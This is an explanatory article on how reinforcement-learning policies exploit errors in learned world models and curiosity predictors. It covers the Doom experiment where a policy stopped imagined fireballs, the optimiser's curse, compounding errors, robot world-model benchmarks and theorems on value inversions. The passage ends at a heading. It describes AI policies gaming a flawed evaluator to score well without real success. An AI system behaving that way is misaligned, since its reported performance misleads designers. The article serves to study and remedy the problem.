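# How policies exploit learned world models and curiosity predictors

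## A policy and a predictor trained side by side

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment such as a video game or a factory floor, receives occasional numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. Some agents train two networks together, a policy that chooses actions and a predictor that forecasts what will happen next. A good predictor can stand in for the environment, so the agent can practise without wearing out a real machine. The predictor's mistakes are also useful because they show where the agent still has something to learn. But in both uses the policy's training depends on the predictor's output, and the policy can raise its score without achieving what its designers intended.

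### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot on a grid of squares has to reach its charging dock. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the robot's square. The *actions* are moves to a neighbouring square. The *reward* is 10 when the robot reaches the dock and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is the part of the agent that chooses actions. For each state, it gives either an action or a probability for each available action.

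Two routes lead to the dock. The short one takes three moves but crosses a wet tile, where the robot has an even chance of skidding into a corner and staying there. The long one takes six moves and is dry. Since a reward soon is usually worth more than the same reward later, researchers apply a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The *return* is the discounted sum

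G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first move. With γ = 0.9, the long route has a return of 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. The short route has a return of 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 if the robot keeps its footing and 0 if it skids, which averages out at 4.05. This average over chance is the *value* of a policy, J(π) in the notation of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), where π stands for the policy. On the true odds, then, the long route wins.

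The agent has to learn the true odds, and it does so with a *predictor*, a network that takes the current observation and a proposed action and forecasts the next observation. Training a predictor needs no human teacher, because the actual next observation arrives one step later. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the gap between forecast and outcome, usually measured as the squared difference. A predictor that forecasts reward as well as the next state, and is accurate and complete enough to serve as a simulator, is called a *world model*. The term now also covers very large systems. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), describes emerging world models that learn how an environment will evolve from images and video, often at internet scale.

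### Practising inside a learned model

Model-based reinforcement learning, in the form that matters here, runs as a cycle.

1. The agent acts in the real environment, at first more or less at random, and stores what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
2. The predictor trains on this record.
3. The predictor's weights now stay fixed, and the policy practises. It picks an action, the world model generates a next state and a reward, the policy picks again, and so on. The resulting sequence is an *imagined rollout*.
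4. An optimiser adjusts the policy so that the average return of its imagined rollouts goes up.
5. The agent takes the improved policy back to the real environment, collects fresh experience, and the cycle starts over.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes such a cycle, though its tasks were simple enough that one pass was sufficient, starting from 10,000 rollouts of random behaviour. The approach is attractive because a computer can generate imagined rollouts in bulk, while real ones take time and sometimes break things.

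The idea is much older than the large networks now used for it. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented Dyna, a family of agents that learn alternately from the world and from a learned model of it, and tested it on a navigation task. Sutton's 1991 overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, already allows for planning with world models that are "ofttimes incorrect".

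Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, published in the same proceedings as Sutton's 1990 paper, uses the model differently. A controller network (a policy, in present terms) receives "pain" and "pleasure" signals and is trained to bring them to fixed desired levels, by minimising the squared differences between desired and actual signals. The controller alone cannot determine how a slightly different action would have changed the pain, because that dependence runs through the outside world. So a second network learns to predict all of the controller's inputs, including pain and pleasure, and the training procedure computes the missing derivatives from that network. The error is calculated from the actual signals, but the direction in which the controller's weights move comes from the model, so a wrong model can move them in the wrong direction.

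Schmidhuber also identified a problem with training the two networks at the same time, which he called deadlock. The controller may settle on one action that looks best according to an imperfect model and keep repeating it. The model then becomes very good at predicting the consequences of that action and learns nothing about the alternatives. If the robot's world model wrongly predicts a locked door on the long route, the policy avoids the door, the robot never collects real experience of it, and the error remains. If the model wrongly predicts that the wet tile is safe, the policy heads for the tile, the robot skids, and the predictor receives the example it lacked, as long as the agent keeps going back to the real environment. Errors that make a course of action look too good therefore tend to lead to the experience that would correct them. Until they are corrected, they also determine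 what the policy does, and this continues indefinitely if the agent never collects more data.

### Rewarding the predictor's mistakes

Curiosity-driven learning keeps the predictor but changes what the policy is rewarded for. When the robot reaches the wet tile again, the predictor forecasts a clean crossing, but the robot makes the move in the real environment and skids. The gap between forecast and outcome is both the predictor's loss and the policy's reward. Training adjusts the predictor's weights to make the gap smaller next time, while making the policy more likely to choose moves that lead to gaps of this kind. This reward is usually called *intrinsic reward* because the agent computes it itself instead of getting it from a task. The method doesn't need imagined rollouts, because the agent measures each error against the real outcome.

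Schmidhuber's 1990 paper also proposes this scheme, in a sentence or two near the end, suggesting that the controller get extra reward whenever the model's expectations and reality disagree. He devoted a paper to the idea the next year, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*. The "boredom" sets in as the predictor improves on some part of the environment. The errors there shrink, the reward shrinks with them, and the policy moves on to parts that the predictor still gets wrong. With a trained world model, switching from practising to exploring can take a very small change. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the loss function that trained the model can, with its sign flipped, serve as a reward for acting in the real environment.

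### What each policy gains from an error

Learning in a world model and curiosity-driven learning both train a policy against a fallible predictor, but only curiosity-driven learning is a minimax, or zero-sum, game. The predictor is trained to reduce its error, L, on the experience that the policy gathers, while the policy is trained to increase L. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, calls the model M and the controller C and writes, "The loss of M is the gain of C." He regards generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, as a special case of the same game.

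The policy and the predictor are strictly opposed only while prediction error is the policy's entire reward. If the policy is also rewarded for reaching the dock, it may get more reward by passing up some errors. Even strict opposition can still help the predictor, because a policy trained to find errors collects the examples from which the predictor can learn the most, provided that there is something to learn from them.

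With imagined rollouts the policy's objective is different. Write Ĵ(π) for the value of a policy according to the world model, and J(π) for its value in reality. The optimiser raises Ĵ, which one can split in two:

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)]

The first term is real performance. The bracket is the amount by which the world model overestimates that performance, and it can be positive, negative or zero. The optimiser maximises the sum without distinguishing between the two terms. Errors that overestimate the policy's performance therefore raise its score, errors that underestimate it lower the score, and errors that don't affect reward leave it unchanged.

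| Error in the world model | Policy scored on imagined rollouts | Policy rewarded for prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that the wet tile is safe | Gains: the short route scores 8.1, where its true value is 4.05 | Gains by crossing the tile |
| Forecasts a locked door on the long route | Loses: the long route scores 0, where its true value is 5.9 | Gains by trying the door |
| Forecasts the wrong colour for a wall | No effect | Gains by facing the wall |

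The predictor is not trained on Ĵ. Its training lowers the average error over the stored record, regardless of which errors will later matter to a policy. Suppose that one stored step in a thousand concerns the wet tile. A predictor that is wrong only about the tile has a very low average error, but its mistake doubles the apparent value of the short route from 4.05 to 8.1, which puts it ahead of the long one. The optimiser then picks the short route, and the robot collects 4.05 on average when it could have collected 5.9. This is *model exploitation*, in which the policy does well under the world model because of the model's errors, and worse in reality.

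The two cases also differ in whether designers want the policy to find prediction errors. In curiosity-driven learning they do, and they build the reward for that purpose. In model-based training, the policy finds errors as an unintended by-product of seeking high returns, and it finds only errors that inflate the predicted returns.

### Two reasons for a wrong forecast

A forecast can fail because the predictor has had too little experience or because the outcome is random. Suppose a die is loaded so that it lands on six half the time. A predictor with no data on this die might start by giving six a probability of one in six. Its uncertainty about the loading is *epistemic*, which means it comes from a lack of data and shrinks with more throws. After 100 throws, the observed frequency of sixes will typically be within about 0.05 of the true probability, and after 10,000 throws, within about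 0.005. By then the predictor can have a good estimate of the loading, but it still can't reliably predict whether the next throw will be a six. This remaining uncertainty is *aleatoric*, from the Latin word for a dice player, and no amount of data removes it.

The two can be separated in the predictor's error. Score a six as 1 and anything else as 0, let p be the true probability of a six, and let q be the predictor's forecast. The expected squared error is

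p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

With p = 1/2 and q = 1/6, the first term is 0.25 and the second is about 0.11. The first is the error due to chance, which the predictor can't reduce. The second is the error from not knowing the loading, which learning can remove, lowering the total from 0.36 to 0.25.

A policy rewarded for prediction error receives both terms. The 0.11 fades as the predictor learns, which is the boredom that Schmidhuber intended, but the 0.25 remains on every throw, however many there are. Schmidhuber (1991) noted in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that in an environment with randomness, the controller will concentrate on what is inherently unpredictable and collect reward there even though the model cannot improve. The standard example today is the noisy TV, a screen of random static that a curious agent can watch indefinitely.

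Randomness alone does much less harm to a policy that trains in imagined rollouts. A world model that gives the robot an even chance of skidding on the wet tile can't predict the outcome of any one crossing, but it still computes the correct value, 4.05. The harm comes from what the model hasn't learned. Suppose the record contains only three crossings of the tile, all without a skid. With even odds, this happens one time in eight, and a predictor trained on those crossings would likely forecast that the tile is safe. Policies therefore mainly exploit epistemic uncertainty, and most work on remedies has looked for ways to measure it.

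The division into two kinds doesn't quite fit real networks. A predictor may be too small to represent a regular but complicated pattern, and then its error persists however much data it receives, even if nothing in the environment is random. Schmidhuber lists both such computational limits and randomness as reasons a curious controller may get stuck.

### Exploitation without intent

A policy can exploit a world model without scheming, although the word "exploit" suggests otherwise, as does "Cheating the World Model", the title Ha and Schmidhuber gave one part of their paper. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces the problem to the optimiser itself, which can find behaviour that works in simulation and fails in reality even when no adversary has planted it.

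Even a simple optimiser can lead a policy to exploit a world model. *World Models* uses an evolution strategy, which tries a batch of settings for the policy's weights inside the world model, then draws the next batch from near the settings that scored better. It uses only the final score from each run, so it favours higher-scoring settings whether they suit the game or trigger a flaw in the model. In a learned copy of the video game Doom, the policy it produced learned to keep the monsters from firing, using a single linear formula with 1,088 adjustable numbers.

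## How a policy finds the errors of its world model

The search that produced the Doom policy could find flaws in the world model without being designed to, because picking the best-scoring candidate out of many tends to favor one whose score the model overestimates.

### Picking the best of many estimates

Suppose an agent has to choose among 1,000 plans, each with a true value of 0. The world model's estimate for a plan is the true value plus an error. The errors average zero, so the model does not overestimate plans on average. For 900 of the plans, which resemble the training data, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. For the other 100, which lead into situations that the training data barely covered, the standard deviation is 1.

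If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 900 lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so the best of the well-modelled plans looks worth about 0.3. The largest of 100 errors lies about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the best of the poorly modelled plans looks worth about 2.5. The agent picks that plan, expects 2.5 and gets 0. A well-modelled plan could win only if all 100 poorly modelled plans scored below about 0.3, and the chance of that is far less than one in a billion. The agent therefore almost always picks from the tenth of the plans that are poorly modelled, because the model's errors are largest there. Decision analysts call the general effect the optimiser's curse.

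In this example, the agent's chosen plan turns out worse than predicted, but the agent loses nothing by choosing it because no better plan was available. If we add one well-modelled plan that is truly worth 1, the agent will almost always choose a worthless plan that looks worth 2.5 instead. Even if the added plan were truly worth 3, the agent would reject it about one time in eight.

A test of average accuracy does little to reveal this problem. Across all 1,000 plans, the root-mean-square error is about 0.33. A model with errors of that size everywhere would look equally accurate on the test, but the highest of its 1,000 estimates would be inflated by only about 1.1. The extra inflation comes from the errors being much larger for some plans than for others. Searching a million plans instead of 1,000 raises the largest normal error only from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations, whereas reaching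 a region where the errors are ten times as large multiplies the inflation by ten.

Real planners search on this scale. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports that the standard planner in TD-MPC2, an agent that plans a few steps ahead, scores 512 three-step action sequences in each of six rounds, which takes 9,216 calls to the world model per decision. The planner that *Dream-MPC* proposes refines five candidates and needs 15 calls. If errors were independent, the top candidate's score would be about 3.0 standard deviations too high with 512 candidates and about 1.2 with five. These figures exaggerate the difference, because neighbouring action sequences share much of their error and the standard planner averages over its better candidates instead of taking the top one.

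Training a policy repeats the selection many times. In each round of their evolution strategy, Ha and Schmidhuber scored 64 settings of the policy's weights, each by its average over 16 rollouts with different random seeds. This averaging cuts the effect of luck to a quarter, but it doesn't reduce the effect of an error in the world model, which is the same in all 16 rollouts.

### Leaving the training data

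The list in the example included the poorly modelled plans from the start, whereas in training the policy reaches such plans as it changes. The predictor learns from states that earlier behaviour visited, and a policy that improves on that behaviour will, almost by definition, visit other states. Ha and Schmidhuber give this as the usual reason why a policy that looks good in the model fails outside it.

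Their Doom experiment shows how large the shift can be. The only task is to stay alive, and all the training data came from a player that moved at random and survived about 210 time steps on average. An imagined game can last up to 2,100 steps, so a policy that does well in it spends most of its time past the point where nearly all the recorded games had ended.

Outside the training data, predictions can be too high or too low. Spieler and Behnke tested this on Dog Run, a task in which a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions learns to run. They used the value networks, which estimate future return, from a version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner to evaluate the episodes of a much stronger agent. The networks predicted nearly the same, far too low value for every episode. The underestimates were much smaller when the agent had trained with its sampling-based planner, which tries a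 wider range of actions.

Like the door wrongly predicted to be locked on the robot's grid, such an underestimate tends to persist because the policy stays away and doesn't collect the data that would correct it. In offline reinforcement learning, overestimates also go uncorrected because the dataset is fixed.

### Errors that compound

A world model usually predicts one step at a time, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. Let e be the gap between the imagined state and the real one. Suppose that every step adds a fresh error ε and that the dynamics multiply the existing gap by a factor L. Then

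e(t+1) = L·e(t) + ε

and after H steps the gap is ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and H = 50, the gap depends heavily on L. A marble settling in a bowl has L below 1 because differences in its starting position die away, and with L = 0.9 the gap never exceeds 0.1. With L = 1 it reaches 0.5. In a system that magnifies small differences, L is above 1, and with L = 1.1 the gap reaches 11.6, more than a thousand times the single-step error.

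This calculation assumes that all the errors push in the same direction, which they often don't for a fixed sequence of actions. With L = 1 and errors of random sign, 100 steps typically produce a gap of about 0.1, because most of the errors cancel. If they all have the same sign, the gap is 1. Training can favor policies whose actions make the errors add up. Suppose a model slightly overstates how far a robot's wheels carry it when it turns left, and slightly understates it for right turns. These errors would mostly cancel if the robot drove randomly, but a policy rewarded for distance would learn to turn left.

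The imagined states can also stop resembling real ones. After the first step, the model takes its own output as input, and a small distortion may turn that input into something that never occurred in training. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes how this happens in models that work on images. An encoder compresses the image into a code, a dynamics network predicts the next code, and a decoder turns that code back into an image. If the encoder produces a faulty code, the error carries into everything that follows.

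Discounting limits the harm from errors in distant predictions. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps ahead counts for half a percent of its undiscounted value, so errors in predicting it hardly matter. With γ = 0.99, it still counts for about 60 percent. Agents can also plan over fewer steps. Spieler and Behnke found that longer planning horizons sometimes made performance worse. They suspect that inaccurate predictions are the cause, especially when the planning horizon is longer than the one used to train the model.

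### Gradients and hidden states

The search described so far uses only the scores that the world model returns. Many agents also let the optimiser compute derivatives through the model, as in Schmidhuber's 1990 scheme. Here the optimiser uses them to move the actions in the direction that raises the predicted return, which takes far less computation than trying hundreds of sequences. The predicted return is the true return plus an error, so its slope is the true slope plus the slope of the error, and a small error can have a steep slope. Suppose the error for an action a is 0.01 × sin(1000a). It never exceeds 0.01, so the model would do very well on almost any test, but the slope of the error reaches 10. If the true return rises with slope 1, the optimiser will mostly follow the error.

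Spieler and Behnke compared gradients through a learned model with gradients through the true simulator on a pendulum swing-up task. As the planning horizon grew, the simulator's gradients stayed within reasonable bounds, but the variance of the learned model's gradients rose sharply. The signal-to-noise ratio deteriorated badly beyond ten steps for an older gradient-based planner, and less so for their own planner, which starts from a trained policy's actions. Noisy gradients are a separate problem from exploitation, because they can leave a search without a consistent direction. The comparison shows that the learned model's gradients are less reliable than its predicted values, but not that a policy gained a false return from them.

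The Doom policy had a different kind of access, to the world model's internal state. Its 1,088 weights applied to 64 numbers that encoded the current image and 1,024 numbers from the memory of the network that predicted the next one. That memory summarizes what has happened so far, and the imagined game also uses it to generate what happens next, including whether a monster fires. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player the internal states and memory of the game engine, and they say that it allowed the agent to explore ways of manipulating those states directly.

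### The Doom experiment

The game is a scenario called Take Cover. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 games is more than 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained two networks on their 10,000 recorded games of random play. One, with about 4.4 million parameters, learned to compress each image. The other, with about 1.7 million, learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then froze both networks and trained the policy inside the imagined game. They used the real game only to make the recordings and to test the trained policy.

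In early experiments, the policy found a trick that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the policy moved in a way that extinguished it, which no move can do in the real game. The world model was inaccurate in other ways too, and didn't even track the number of monsters.

To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the imagined game more random. The prediction network outputs a mixture of five bell curves rather than a single next image, so it can represent distinct developments, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. The imagined game draws its next state from this mixture, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature, the game nearly always takes the most likely development, and at a high one, unlikely developments come up more often. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures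 and tested each over 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the policy got a nearly perfect score in the imagined game and did slightly worse than random play in the real one. With so little randomness, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Presumably not firing was more likely at any given moment, so the model always predicted it. Every policy would have scored about 2,100, so training could not favor one policy over another. The gap between the imagined and real scores came from a large model error and a policy that never had to learn to dodge, not from the fireball trick. The paper doesn't say whether the same explanation applies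 to the row for 0.50.

At a temperature of 1.00, where the model samples from its unaltered predictions, the fireballs returned, but the imagined score was still about a third higher than the real one. At 1.15, the policy survived longer in the real game than in the imagined one, lasting 1,092 steps compared with 918. The best entry on the public leaderboard had scored 820.

Added randomness probably helped in two ways besides bringing back the fireballs. First, it made tricks that exploit the model's memory less reliable, because such a trick needs the memory to evolve in a particular way and random draws keep disrupting that. This lowers the average score of a policy that relies on the trick more than that of a policy that simply dodges, since ordinary dodging works against many different fireballs. Second, it made the imagined game harder than the real one. Fireballs moved less predictably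 and the player sometimes died for no visible reason, so a policy had to leave a margin of safety. The model went from overestimating real performance by about 1,900 steps to underestimating it by 174.

At a temperature of 1.30, the imagined game had become too hard to learn much from, and the real score fell to 753, although it varied less from game to game. The imagined scores don't show that 1.15 is the best setting, so finding it took tests in the real game, which a world model is supposed to avoid. The temperature also adds the same kind of noise everywhere, whether or not the model has enough data about the situation. Later methods, such as ensembles, try to measure where the model is unreliable.

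### Where present models go wrong

The world models of 2026 are much larger and produce convincing video, but their errors are still unevenly spread. Hansen and Wang built a dataset called MMBench2 to find where these errors occur. It contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, with recorded actions and rewards, and researchers can run the simulators to check what would really have happened. Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and sorted its failures into three types.

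- The encoder and decoder may misrepresent the scene before any prediction takes place. Shown a maze that wasn't in its training data, the model can reproduce the player and the goal in the right positions but surround them with the walls of another maze.
- The dynamics network may ignore the action, so that the video continues plausibly whatever the agent does.
- A longer rollout may depart from the rules of the environment. In Pong, the ball can jump back into play after a point.

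All three were concentrated in regions where the data was sparse, especially near the edge of the states it covered. Some signs of trouble in the model could also be measured without knowing the right answer. One is how much a predicted code changes when the decoder turns it into an image and the encoder compresses it again. Another is how much predictions differ when only the random seed changes. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, the rank correlation between each sign and rollout quality had an absolute value of about 0.80.

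A correlation with coverage could have other causes, since rarely visited situations may simply be harder to predict, so Hansen and Wang also changed the data. On ten tasks that the model had never seen, its rollouts were about 12 decibels worse, on a standard measure of image similarity, than a video that just repeats the last frame. They then fine-tuned the model on 50 trajectories per task. The rollouts became better than the repeated frame, by 2.7 decibels with trajectories of random actions and by 3.9 with human play. When they fine-tuned only the dynamics network, and not the encoder or decoder, the random trajectories barely helped, and the rollouts were still 11 decibels worse than the repeated frame. These results support their view that coverage is the main problem, and show how much a fault in the encoder degrades all later stages. However, they tested only simulated tasks and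 one fairly small model, and they leave open whether the findings hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots.

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested world models for robots against 335 recorded episodes of robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. In the episodes under human control, about 40 percent of the attempts failed. The team gave each model the opening image and the recorded actions, then compared the video it generated with what had really happened. In one case, the real gripper closed beside the fruit and came away empty, but in the generated video it picked the fruit up.

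The models predicted the robot's motion much better than the motion of the objects it handled. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how closely the motion matched the recording, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object. All seven models scored higher for the arm. The arm is easier to predict because its motion follows closely from the commands, while the object's motion depends on contact and friction. But the reward in such tasks nearly always depends on the object.

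Performance also fell over time, as one would expect if errors compound. On one robot, the overall score of Cosmos 3 dropped from 54.0 over the first 30 seconds to 26.6 over full episodes of about two minutes. The best model, GE-Sim 2.0, fell less, from 73.9 to 63.3, but it still got only about 60 percent of the physical outcomes right over full episodes.

When a world model predicts success for a movement that missed, the error is especially hard to catch automatically. *MEND* (2026) distinguishes predicted states that could not occur under any action, such as an object appearing from nowhere, from states that are possible but wrong for the action taken. A check for physical plausibility can catch the impossible states, but it would not flag fruit in a gripper, which is wrong only because this particular movement missed.

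*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 configurations of current models and found that optimism bias, the tendency to show success after a failing action, was widespread. The test took action sequences that work and spoiled them, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. The paper attributes the bias to robot datasets, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained on them can predict the rest of a video quite well from the opening image alone, because a gripper next to a fruit is usually about to pick it up. Training therefore does little to teach the model what happens when the action is slightly off.

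This would again be a coverage problem, with too few failures in the training data. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct support. It tested robot world models that also output a value between 0 and 1 for how well an action sequence will do. On one suite of simulated tasks, a released model gave a value above 0.5 to 79 percent of the sequences that had demonstrably failed. Fine-tuning on such failures reduced the share to between 30 and 43 percent. But missing failures can't be the only cause, because the robot data that Duan and colleagues used to adapt models to one of their robots already contained about 20 percent failed or clumsy attempts.

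Value estimates can also be too pessimistic. On another suite, the corresponding model of Xu and colleagues gave high values to only 2.5 percent of the failures, but it also gave low values to 99.7 percent of the successes. On both suites, the model was close to chance at ranking successes above failures. Such values give a planner almost no useful information, so small errors determine which plan it ranks highest.

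When a world model overestimates success, it does so most for weak policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared success rates in generated video with those in a simulator, using four robot policies on three two-armed tasks. For the existing models it tested, the fitted line put the success rate in video at 0.919 times the simulator rate plus 0.087. By that line, a policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time in the simulator appears to succeed about 18 percent of the time in video, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time appears to succeed about 91 percent.

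None of these robot measurements involved a policy trained to exploit the model. The actions came from recordings, deliberate alterations or policies trained elsewhere. The measurements show which errors exist, and an optimiser would select the false successes. How much a policy would gain from these errors depends on the search and on how often it returns to the real robot.

### A case with little exploitation

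Spieler and Behnke found little model exploitation in their own agent. They used Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing a two-link pendulum upright using a motor at only one joint. The motion is chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. They compared the returns the model predicted for a trained policy with the returns the policy actually got, over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The differences were quite small, and they concluded that the policy may not be exploiting the model at all.

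They suggest two reasons. The agent looked only 15 steps ahead in this version, which left errors little time to grow. It also replanned after every real move, using the actual state it observed and discarding the rest of the imagined future, so a mistaken forecast could mislead it for only one move. It probably also helped that the planner considered only five candidates, all close to what the trained policy would have done, and that the agent kept collecting real experience during training. An uncertainty penalty can't explain the result, because they left theirs out of this version.

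The finding comes from a single task with one motor, and Spieler and Behnke warn that models of other environments may be less accurate. A small gap also doesn't prove that the policy is good, since the agent averaged 147 out of a possible 1,000 points on this task. On the far more complex Dog Run, Spieler and Behnke measured the errors of the value networks instead. They found that TD-MPC2 overestimated its returns early in training and underestimated them towards the end.

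The Doom policy trained in imagined games of up to 2,100 steps, in a model that was trained only on random play and never corrected. On Acrobot, by contrast, the imagined futures were 15 steps long and the model kept learning from the agent's own experience. The two experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which of these differences caused the different results.

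## How accurate a world model must be before its rankings can be trusted

The Doom and Acrobot experiments differed both in how far ahead the agent looked and in how accurate its model was. The *simulation lemma* connects the two. It bounds the error in a world model's estimate of any policy's return, given the model's one-step prediction error and the span of time over which rewards count.

Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to analyse E3, an algorithm that learns an unknown environment well enough to act almost optimally in it. E3 counts how often it has tried each action in each state. With enough tries, the estimated probabilities for a state come close to the true ones, and E3 then treats the state as known. Kearns and Singh used the lemma to work out how many tries are enough.

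### One-step error and the squared horizon

The usual measure of one-step error is the *total variation distance* between the true and predicted probabilities of the next state. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, which equals the amount of probability one would have to move to make the predicted probabilities match the true ones. If the robot skids on the wet tile half the time and the model predicts a skid one time in ten, the probabilities of skidding and of crossing safely are each off by 0.4, so the distance is 0.4. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions.

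Suppose also that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts rewards correctly. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, start from the standard form of the lemma, in which every policy π satisfies

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*. It equals 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is the highest possible return when no reward exceeds 1. With γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, and with γ = 0.99 it is 100.

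The horizon enters squared because a longer horizon gives the model more chances to go wrong and also makes each mistake more costly. This is easiest to see in a task of H steps without discounting. At every step, the model may send a fraction δ of the probability to the wrong state. A mistake in the first transition can spoil the rewards of the H − 1 steps that follow, a mistake in the next can spoil H − 2, and so on. The total is

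δ[(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1] = δH(H − 1)/2

With δ = 0.001 and 15 steps, the predicted return is off by at most about 0.1. With the same δ and the 2,100 steps of the Doom game, the bound is about 2,204. A player who survives to the end scores 2,100, so this bound guarantees nothing.

Lobel and Parr traced this absurdity to the standard proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh δ of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced everything. They tracked the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the real and the imagined states have in common. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. Writing h for the effective horizon, their bound is

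|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

For h = 100 and δ = 0.02, the old bound is 198, even though no return can exceed 100, and the new bound is 66. When δ is very small, the denominator is close to 1 and the two bounds are nearly equal, so the new bound still grows with the square of the horizon.

No smaller bound would hold in every case. Suppose that in reality the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, while in the model it has a 1 percent chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. With h = 100, this error of one percentage point lowers the predicted return to about 50, half the real return of 100.

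The lemma also bounds how much the agent loses by trusting the model. If every prediction is off by at most B, the model can underrate the best policy by at most B and overrate the policy the agent selects by at most B. The selected policy is therefore at most 2B worse than the best one.

### From wrong values to wrong rankings

An optimiser uses a world model to compare policies, so a model that halved every return would still lead it to the right choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by rankings. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

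J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Such a pair is a *value inversion*. The robot's two routes are an example, because the dry route is really worth more (5.9 against 4.05) but the model ranks the wet route higher (8.1 against 5.9).

A model's prediction error can be a very poor guide to its rankings. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows this with two small tasks. In one, two actions lead to a reward with nearly equal probability, say 50 and 49.5 percent, and a model that is off by a percentage point ranks the worse action higher. An arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking if the two probabilities are close enough. In the other task, the model is completely wrong about a transition but still values every policy correctly, because the transition doesn't affect reward.

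### Why inversions are hard to avoid

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* states that an imperfect model can avoid inversions only by being *equivalent* to reality or *trivial*. An equivalent model ranks all policies exactly as reality does, including ties, while a trivial model gives all policies the same value. A trivial model counts as unexploitable, but a policy trained in it may be useless. The Doom model at a temperature of 0.10, whose monsters never fired, was close to trivial.

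One might hope for something in between, such as a coarse model that treats some unequal policies as equal but never reverses a pair. The theorem rules this out for any set of policies that contains an *open set*. A set is open if, for each policy in it, all sufficiently small changes to the action probabilities give another policy in the set. On any policy set containing an open set, every model that is neither trivial nor equivalent to reality inverts at least one pair. (The theorem also assumes that the real values are not all the same.)

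The proof compares the gradient of J, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises its real value fastest, with the gradient of Ĵ. If the two gradients point in different directions, the policy can be changed in some direction that raises one value and lowers the other. A small step forward and a small step back along that direction then give an inverted pair, two policies that J and Ĵ rank in opposite orders.

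If the robot takes the wet route with probability p, the policy's real value is 5.9 − 1.85p and the model's estimate is 5.9 + 2.2p. The estimate rises with p while the real value falls, so the model misranks any two policies that differ in p.

A slight disagreement between the model and reality can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a robot makes two unrelated decisions and gets them right with probabilities x and y. The real return is x + y, but the model estimates it as x + 0.9y. If a change to the policy lowers x by 0.095 and raises y by 0.1, the real return rises by 0.005 while the model's estimate falls by 0.005.

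In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way throughout the open set. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. The agreement therefore extends to all policies, and the proof shows that the model must then be equivalent to reality.

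The theorem's inverted pairs can occur even among policies that sensible training could produce. The theorem covers the set of all policies whose value is within some small margin of the best, because a small enough change to a good policy keeps it inside the margin. It also covers nearly deterministic policies, such as those that give one action in each state a probability of at least 0.99, because the probabilities can still vary between 0.99 and 1. This room for variation disappears only when the policies must be exactly deterministic.

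When a world model ranks two policies in the wrong order, the loss from choosing the worse one is the difference between their real returns. If every policy in the set is within 0.01 of the best real return, this loss is at most 0.01. It can be larger among policies that are nearly optimal according to the world model, because their real returns may be far apart.

### The safe horizon

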